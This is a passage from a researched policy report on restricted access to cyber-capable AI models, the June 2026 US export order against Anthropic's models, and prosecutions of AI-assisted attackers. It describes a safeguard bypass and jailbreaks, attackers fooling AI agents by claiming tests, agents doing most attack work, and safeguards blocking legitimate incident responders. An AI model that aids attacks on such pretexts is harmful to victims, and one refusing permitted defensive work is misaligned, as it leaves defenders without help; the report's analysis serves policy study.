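Security companies also pass the benefits of restricted models to their customers. OpenAI lets partners such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build its models into their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), but other Daybreak users may not resell or share their access. Its partners had announced more than 35 products and services by September.

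Anthropic controls this route more tightly. Under one arrangement, a security firm's staff use the model and give customers only finished work they have reviewed. Under another, customers use a defensive product but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own requests. These limits let a small business benefit from the model without an account that could leak, but Anthropic has to trust the firm serving that business to enforce them.

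### Legitimate users who are shut out

Independent researchers can get only limited access, because the higher tiers of both programmes are for organisations. A freelancer who specialises in exploits may have found more serious flaws than most corporate teams, but has to work with a model that refuses nearly all advanced requests. Forming a company doesn't necessarily help. A one-person firm might qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if the firm itself had an accreditation or had been credited with a recently discovered flaw. Otherwise, it would need a second certified tester and a year of trading.

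OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarises complaints that the vetting programmes and guardrails hinder both these researchers and ordinary defenders. Verified users still get some refusals, as OpenAI and Anthropic both warn them.

The wait for approval can itself cause trouble in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, according to SANS's *SEC536*. The responders used an open-weight model on their own computers instead. A two-day wait is reasonable for planned work but long when an intruder is already inside the network, so defenders would do better to apply before they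 are attacked.

Verified individuals can also lose access through no fault of their own. On 19 August 2026, several users found that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared without warning. In the forum discussion *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI staff blamed a technical problem affecting "a limited set of users" and asked them to verify their identities again. Some reported that they failed the new check, and at least one could no longer start it after three attempts.

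*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes a user who had been verified for more than a month before losing access. Support staff confirmed that an OpenAI error had removed the access, but wouldn't restore it or change the result of the user's second check. People whose second check went smoothly had less reason to post, so the complaints don't show how many users had this problem. OpenAI has since apologised, but its support staff still can't override a verification decision.

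RUSI warned about this lack of recourse. Letting people appeal to someone with the power to correct mistakes would fix much of the problem, although impostors would also try to win that person's sympathy with false stories.

In poorer countries, money and paperwork can be the first obstacles. Both companies require individuals to have a paid plan or account. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, even those issued by governments, and OpenAI's physical key costs extra. Keys are becoming easier to get. Jadhav (2026), in *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries*, reported that a set made for OpenAI users was now on sale in countries including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. Users can also choose another suitable brand.

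Defenders in a barred region can't get access by buying a key. They still benefit when a verified researcher elsewhere finds a flaw in widely used software and its maker issues a fix. But they get no help with software that only their own hospital or water company runs, or with analysing an attack under way.

### How the developers respond

Anthropic and OpenAI have widened access since the spring. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release, while OpenAI was already trying to reach a broader group of verified defenders (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). By October, individuals could apply through Anthropic's lowest tier to use Mythos models for defensive work.

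OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It started with American organisations that have small security budgets, such as water companies, community banks and local governments, and planned to include partner countries later. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits could help people in every country, including barred ones, because anyone can use the repaired software.

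In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it planned to offer Mythos-class models to more infrastructure operators and software maintainers, in the United States and overseas. It justified continued restrictions by saying that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

Subsidies make access cheaper for people who can pass the checks, but they don't change who is eligible. A water company in Ohio can now get the models at a discount, but OpenAI doesn't give verified access, even at full price, to one in a country where it doesn't offer Daybreak. The companies also still choose whom to help, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes them as a new centre of power in the industry.

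## The United States order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

For two and a half weeks in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic normally checks who applicants are and what work they do, but the government's order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no quick way to find out who was foreign.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme, could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it classifiers that block most requests to find or exploit software flaws.

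The government had tested Fable 5 before its release. The Commerce Department found no significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Several companies raised security issues with the White House, and a message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly had the most influence.

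On Friday, 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Anthropic asked what the problem was. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required it to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

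Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that barring them could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to reopen Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. Reopening Mythos 5 first makes some sense if officials cared most about who had access, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers and Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

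### What the bypass revealed

The Amazon researchers found wording that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, mentioned only the flaws, which it described as minor and already known. Anthropic disclosed the exploit demonstration on 30 June.

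By then, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Using the bypass for these tasks would have added almost nothing to an attacker's cyber capabilities, because several other models that could do them were already available.

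Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also didn't describe how much guidance the other models received, and writing an exploit is easier once somebody has pointed out the flaw. But the result has some outside support. Several officials told reporters that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, had seen the research paper and said it did not describe a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards.

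The test still can't show what a better version of the bypass might have unlocked. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a bypass can get past the outermost safeguards without reaching anything dangerous. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a range of harmful abilities, would have been much more serious. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

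Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging future jailbreaks. The scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first measure.

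### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain how this could happen. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, argued that the bypass made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it and that Amodei had refused. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this.

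The order may also have been a response to unauthorised people gaining access to restricted models, reports of which are cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Such access would be a better reason for alarm than the bypass, since Mythos 5 had few safeguards to get around. But a nationality rule is a poor response, because someone who has taken over an American customer's account appears to be American.

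The decision to act quickly is easier to defend than the decision to restrict access by nationality. On that Friday, officials had a warning from a credible company about a model that had been public for three days. If they had waited and the warning was right, attackers could have spent the weekend producing exploits that nobody could take back. Officials had no ordinary procedure for stopping a release, because an executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary reviews. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

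The controls' 18-day duration is harder to explain. Anthropic announced on the first evening that other models could do what Amazon's report described, and officials could have tested that claim within days. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If the abilities in the report were dangerous, leaving them available in GPT-5.5 gave attackers an easy alternative. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

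Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does such evaluations. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

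### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), no earlier letter had been nearly as broad.

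The letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

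The second provision is an odd basis for a worldwide rule because it concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Anthropic also needed a licence to serve civilians in countries not on the list, such as Portugal.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send a question to the company's computers and get an answer back. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

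The Bureau of Industry and Security had treated remote access as a service. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no controlled technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

The rules on "deemed exports" to foreigners inside the United States also don't clearly cover a chatbot, since they apply only to a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely having potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, because the technology stays hidden. A Fable user sees neither the program nor its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

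The government had two plausible replies. The first is that customers can sometimes copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules on deemed exports exempt finished programs, even though people can work backwards from a finished program to its source code. The second reply is that an answer can itself be controlled technology if it contains the know-how for a cyber weapon. That could justify controls on certain answers, but the letter covered the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with recipes. Rozenshtein argues that to defend such a broad ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

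Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle part of this dispute by letting the bureau control remote access to items covered by export law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. Its existence suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked this power.

A court might have answered the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. But Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on the theory, so officials could use it again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary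 reviews.

### Whom a nationality test lets in

If Anthropic had been able to sort its users, the order would have produced results like these:

| Person | Could a court punish them for misuse? | Could they use the models without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio who plans to rob a company | Yes | Yes |
| French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa | Yes | No |
| Canadian with a green card in Seattle | Yes | Yes |
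| Hospital security team in London | Yes, in Britain | No |
| American living in Moscow | Probably not | Unclear |
| Russian hacker in Moscow | Probably not | No |

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called it absurd that American companies could export AI chips to China while Canadian green-card holders in the United States couldn't use leading models. But the export regulations don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. His comparison holds for a Canadian on a temporary work visa, whom American police could arrest just as easily.

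The American in Moscow is a harder case because accounts of the order differ. Anthropic described a ban on foreign nationals, which would leave this person free to log in. Lutnick's letter also covered supplying the models to any foreign destination, whoever the user was, so it arguably shut out Americans abroad. On that reading, the order tested both nationality and location, and most of its benefit came from the location test, which excluded people in safe havens. But that test also excluded everyone in Britain, Japan and Germany, where police regularly cooperate with American investigators.

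For people inside the United States, nationality indicates almost nothing about whether the law can reach them and little about their intentions. A nationality rule would have barred Peter Williams, the Australian who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, but also every honest Australian at the company. It would not have barred any American citizens among the three American intelligence and military veterans who went to hack for the United Arab Emirates.

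Officials might reply that they were worried about foreign intelligence agencies, not about who could be prosecuted. These agencies can put pressure on their own citizens abroad, for example by threatening relatives at home. Some governments do pose that danger, but it would justify barring citizens of listed countries rather than all foreign nationals. A French engineer's government is an American ally with its own interest in stopping Russian hackers.

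Lutnick seems to have accepted some of this by 26 June. His second letter let Anthropic and approved organisations give their foreign employees access to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The French engineer could now use the model if they worked for one of these organisations, but an American freelancer still could not. Anthropic's verification programme treats a Red Team in a similar way, checking the organisation and relying on it to vouch for its staff.

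### The cost to defenders

Two days after the shutdown, security executives and experts from companies including Nvidia and Adobe asked the government in a letter to lift the order. Reuters counted more than 80 signatures, and ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) later reported more than 100. The letter's signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good", and that many of the signatories regularly used other models for the same work. They also thought it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason, since Chinese models were only months behind.

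These arguments are in tension. Defenders could have switched to other models for a few weeks without losing much if those models were nearly as good. If Mythos 5 was much better, defenders lost more, but so did any attacker who had got hold of it. The signatories can reasonably reply that the attackers they worry about most had never been approved for Mythos 5, so the shutdown mainly affected people who used it for defence.

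Nobody has published a measurement of either effect. The models were offline for less than three weeks, soon after their release, so any change in the number of attacks would be hard to detect. The damage to trust may matter more. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that buyers who can't depend on American technology turn to alternatives, which may be worse at first, and that their money helps those alternatives improve. He gives satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment as earlier examples. But he also thinks exporting freely would let the technology reach China and Russia, and he admits he has no clear solution.

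### The trusted-partner list

Meanwhile, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. Sacks, who had defended the Anthropic order, now warned that restricting access to the best American models could cause the country to lose its lead (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

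Under the June executive order, developers can work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which get new models before the public does. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners, through a new White House programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says this reply is hard to reconcile with what had just happened to Anthropic, and most companies deciding whether to refuse would see the same conflict.

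In August, officials showed the companies a framework for these reviews but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Open-weight models are exempt. It was also unclear who the trusted partners were and whether allied governments could join them.

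Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the system a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described companies competing for a place on the list without knowing how to get one.

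A list of named organisations could be a better guide than nationality to whom the law can reach. Officials can check where a company has its assets and whether its government cooperates with American police. But because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials make these checks, and a hospital in an allied country can't correct a mistake in the criteria. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because organisations on the list may not know what conduct would get them removed. Lutnick reserved the right to change his June list at any time.

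### Newer rules in Washington and Beijing

The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed remote access again in November 2026, this time with a published rule about chips that took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

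The rule requires a licence for the chips, so it largely doesn't depend on whether remote access is an export. The nationality of individual users doesn't matter either. A Chinese engineer at a German carmaker doesn't count towards the limit, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore does. Like Anthropic's ownership restrictions, the rule depends on who controls the customer rather than on whether a court could punish the customer.

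The same rule removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for AI model weights and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The published control list therefore no longer has an entry for weights, the one part of a model that a foreign buyer could take away, although officials could still send another private letter.

China took a different approach in a draft of 16 October, which proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under a similar rule, the June order could not have applied to Anthropic's ordinary customers, because the models stayed on Anthropic's own service. A Chinese developer would need permission to install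 a restricted model on a customer's servers in Brazil, but the same customer could use it over the internet without permission.

This difference probably reflects different aims. Lutnick wanted to stop foreigners from using a capability, while the Chinese draft mainly protects the technology behind it and lets developers earn money from users abroad. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Anyone the June order barred from Fable 5 could have downloaded a published Chinese model instead, and neither the American framework nor the Chinese draft would prevent that now.

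## Which attackers using AI can be identified and prosecuted

Police, AI developers and security companies have described at least 17 cases since 2024 in which people attacked computer systems with the help of AI models or misused stolen access to the models. Police have acted against suspects in two of these cases, and Microsoft has sued suspects in a third. No arrests are publicly known in the other 14, although police may have made some without mentioning AI.

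### Two investigations in South Korea

On 26 October 2026, Seoul police announced that they had caught a group suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal data from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. The group had demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of the organisations, according to Yonhap's *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Police had detained the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, and sent his case to prosecutors. Police were still questioning six other suspects.

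何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that the ringleader of a South Korean hacking group had studied arts and sport and told police he learned to hack from YouTube videos and blogs. From 2019 to 2022 he worked for a security company, where he carried out simulated attacks. At the end of August 2026 he began using an AI coding agent and Artex, a program that runs break-in tests by itself. Police say he then broke into 60 companies in 44 days, compared with about 30 organisations in the previous 12 months.

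That is more than ten times his earlier rate. This is one of the few real cases that give even a rough measure of cyber uplift, and the measure is rough because he also had a year's practice by then.

*‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026) reports the first case in which South Korean police caught someone for large-scale hacking with generative AI. If the accusations are true, the ringleader kept going for 13 months even though he lived within easy reach of the police. Nobody could have checked his identity before he used Artex, because it is open source and anyone can download it.

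Artex also appears in an investigation that has been less successful. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into at least five South Korean lenders. One of them, Shinhan Bank, said the attack affected about 25,000 customers and exposed details such as their incomes and loan limits. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had combined Artex with several AI models, most of them Chinese.

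CrowdStrike also found a session in which the attacker asked an AI coding tool to write a CV. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the CV was for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, China. But the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make this person 19, and nobody has confirmed that the details are genuine. *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese.

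On 8 October, police still did not know whether they were looking for one person or a group. They had 28 internet addresses connected to the attacks, but the attacker had used most of them as cover.

Location and time may explain why a suspect is in custody in only one of these investigations. Seoul police could arrest a man in South Korea themselves, but they would need China's help to arrest someone in Guangdong. They also had much longer to find the Seoul group, which had been leaving evidence for over a year. The bank attacks were about a week old when CrowdStrike published its findings.

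### Amateurs

In July 2026, a 15-year-old in Japan faced charges of obstructing business after an attack on the anime company Bandai Namco Filmworks. The teenager allegedly used ChatGPT to develop the software for the attack, which deleted more than 46,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026).

A 15-year-old may not think much about the risk of arrest, and courts usually treat children more leniently than adults. For such users, the British adverts that warned people searching for booters may be a better model than prosecution. An AI developer can show a warning when somebody asks for help with an attack, without knowing who they are.

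Another amateur used agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into 14 companies, according to *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026). It is unclear whether police have identified this person.

### Extortionists, activists and thieves

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency (The Japan Times, 2025). Anthropic (2025) said the attacker had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to carry out parts of the attack inside victims' networks. It attributed the campaign to one criminal but did not announce an arrest.

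Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers three more cases of this kind:

- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, used Claude against many companies. In one case they took login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic closed their accounts and contacted the authorities.
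- One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist then used Claude to build a searchable website that exposed people connected to a political movement.
- A Russian-speaking extortionist stole data from a company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same person later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never did.

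Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man in Amsterdam in September 2026 in their ShinyHunters investigation. IBTimes UK's *Convicted Hacker Umbreon Arrested on Suspicion of Aiding ShinyHunters* (2026) cites sources who identify him as a hacker with an earlier conviction. The arrest has no known connection to the accounts Anthropic closed, so it can't count as a case of the law reaching an AI user.

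Similar reports involve other companies' products. Members of Aurora, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, used an AI agent from the coding company Cursor against seven companies after telling it the attack was a test, according to IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026). A Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly spent $50 breaking into more than 100 company websites with AI agents (IBTimes UK, *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*, 2026). In November, Google described an attack in which an AI system stole thousands of logins in under six hours with little human involvement (IBTimes UK, *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*, 2026).

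Investigators often know little about attackers who use AI except what language they speak. Language is a poor guide to whether the law can reach someone, since a Russian speaker might live in Moscow, where an arrest is unlikely, or in Berlin, where it is more likely.

### Spies

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributed to a Chinese state group. The operators tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in some cases. Anthropic closed their accounts, according to The Hacker News (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that the operators posed as a security company doing defensive tests.

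The Aurora hackers told a similar lie to Cursor's agent. Verified access might have stopped both groups by requiring evidence that they were real testers, but it would have done so by keeping them out rather than deterring them.

Anthropic's September report describes a 2026 espionage operation in which a Russian-speaking team targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The team's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware. Anthropic thinks the team is part of Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state, but the only personal detail it published about an operator was an online nickname.

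Anthropic learned much more about the other team, which probably worked from Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Two of its members were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The team targeted about 50 organisations and used Claude to search for flaws around the clock, finding more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

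Anthropic closed the Hunan team's accounts too. Students looking for work would normally have a lot to lose from exposure, but an employer that hires offensive hackers might see this experience as a qualification. Chinese police have one reason to act, because the team aimed its hands-on break-ins at Chinese victims. But the team also collected material that matched the interests of state intelligence, so someone in government may have wanted the work done.

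Security companies have found other state groups using AI. Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code together with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to attack government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. If Anthropic closed their accounts, they would still have the DeepSeek model. Genians, a South Korean company, found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky has experimented with several AI tools, including some models that it runs on its own computers and that no developer can cut off.

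### Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft went beyond closing accounts and sued after a group it calls Storm-2139 used customers' stolen credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own. The group mainly produced images rather than hacking tools, and Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* reports that these allegedly included sexual pictures of celebrities made without their consent. The case still shows what an AI supplier can achieve in court against people who misuse its models.

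Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, much as it had done over cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The court let it seize a website connected to the group. When the court unsealed the documents in January 2025, some members began to blame one another, according to The Record. Microsoft later told the court that it had learned names through its own investigation and through discovery, which lets parties to a lawsuit demand evidence.

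In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* named four defendants in the company's lawsuit, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said one aim of the lawsuit was to deter others. It had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them, according to Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits*.

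Microsoft's lawsuit was quite good at identifying people, but identification matters more for some defendants than for others. A British or American court could take money from defendants in its own country, while the defendant in Iran has little to fear except bad publicity and arrest while travelling. Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and elsewhere, which could lead to heavier penalties.

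### How many the law reached

Sorting the 17 cases by type of attacker gives these results:

| Type of attacker | Cases | Known arrests, charges or lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| State group or espionage team | 5: Chinese campaign of 2025, Russian team, Hunan team, hackers in Deepwatch's report, Kimsuky | 0 |
| Organised criminals, possibly in a safe haven | 2: Aurora, Russian-speaking extortionist | 0 |
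| Criminals at least partly in cooperating countries | 2: Seoul group, Storm-2139 | 2 |
| Amateurs | 2: Japanese teenager, attacker of 14 companies | 1 |
| Verified professionals | 0 | 0 |
| Criminals and activists in an unknown location | 6: extortionist of 2025, ShinyHunters affiliates, French-speaking activist, Korean bank attacker, Chinese-speaking website hacker, attacker in Google's report | 0 |

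This is weaker evidence than it seems that the law reaches only criminals in cooperating countries, because the pattern is partly circular. We know that the Seoul group lived in South Korea because police found it there. If the French-speaking activist lives in Lyon and police never find out, the case stays in the bottom row. The true success rate in cooperating countries must therefore be lower than two out of two, but nobody can calculate it without knowing where the people in the bottom row live.

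The circularity doesn't affect the top row in the same way, because investigators usually attribute an attack to a state from its targets and tools, which they can do without catching anyone. None of the five cases involving state groups led to a known arrest, which is also what the earlier evidence on safe havens would predict.

The sample has other biases. Seven of the 17 cases come from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models. A developer that publishes nothing would contribute no cases, so Anthropic's share isn't evidence that Claude is unusually popular with criminals. Anthropic also warns that it picked its most notable and novel cases, so the attackers in the table are probably more skilled than the average attacker.

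Police also choose which cases to announce. They hold press conferences about arrests, not failed investigations, so criminal cases in the news are unusually likely to have a suspect.

Three cases with known legal action look like very few given how many accounts Anthropic has banned. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. The number of attackers is lower, because some users may have broken the rules without attacking anyone, and one operation can hold many accounts. (In an extreme example outside hacking, operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts to copy Claude's abilities, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.) But even if only one account in ten belonged to a separate, serious attacker, that would be 83 attackers banned by one company in one year.

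### Do AI records help to catch anyone?

If identity checks deter misuse by making it traceable, AI developers' records should eventually lead police to some attackers. This is not known to have happened in any of the 17 cases, though it is unclear whether chat logs helped the police in Seoul or Japan.

The CV in the Korean bank case is the nearest example, but a weak one. CrowdStrike found it while analysing the attacker's AI sessions and infrastructure, and neither Lee nor Reuters reports that an AI developer supplied a verified name. By 8 October the CV had given police a lead, but they had no suspect in custody.

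Most of these cases are recent, so it may be too early to expect results. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities where appropriate, and some of it may now be part of secret investigations. The FBI took ten months to confront Peter Williams, even though its agents could simply ask him for an interview.

Conversations may be more useful than account details. People tell chatbots about their studies and job applications, and Anthropic knew that one member of the Hunan team was interviewing for a job. A conversation can also show what a user intended. If police catch the Aurora hackers, a prosecutor could use their false statement about a test as evidence that they knew they needed permission. But users can also lie about themselves, as the two ages in the Korean CV suggest.

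Stolen access is a bigger problem for identity checks. Many customers use AI models through an API key, a string of characters that lets their own software send requests to the developer. If a criminal steals the key, the developer's records point to the customer. The French-speaking activist worked this way for a month. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the Russian-speaking extortionist switched to victims' keys whenever they became available. Storm-2139 also relied on stolen credentials, so at least four of the 17 cases involved stolen access.

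In those cases, checking the customer's passport would not have identified the attacker, and might have led investigators to question an innocent company first. The physical security keys that OpenAI requires for individual Daybreak users are little help against this kind of theft, because software can use an API key without anyone present to plug in a security key. Developers can still look for unusual activity on a customer's API key and disable the key.

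Criminals can also defeat identity checks. The Russian-speaking extortionist opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces by getting past their automated checks, and separately tricked people into completing real checks that the extortionist could then exploit. If the same tricks worked on an AI developer, the developer's records would contain the real name and photo of the wrong person.

### Why no verified professionals appear

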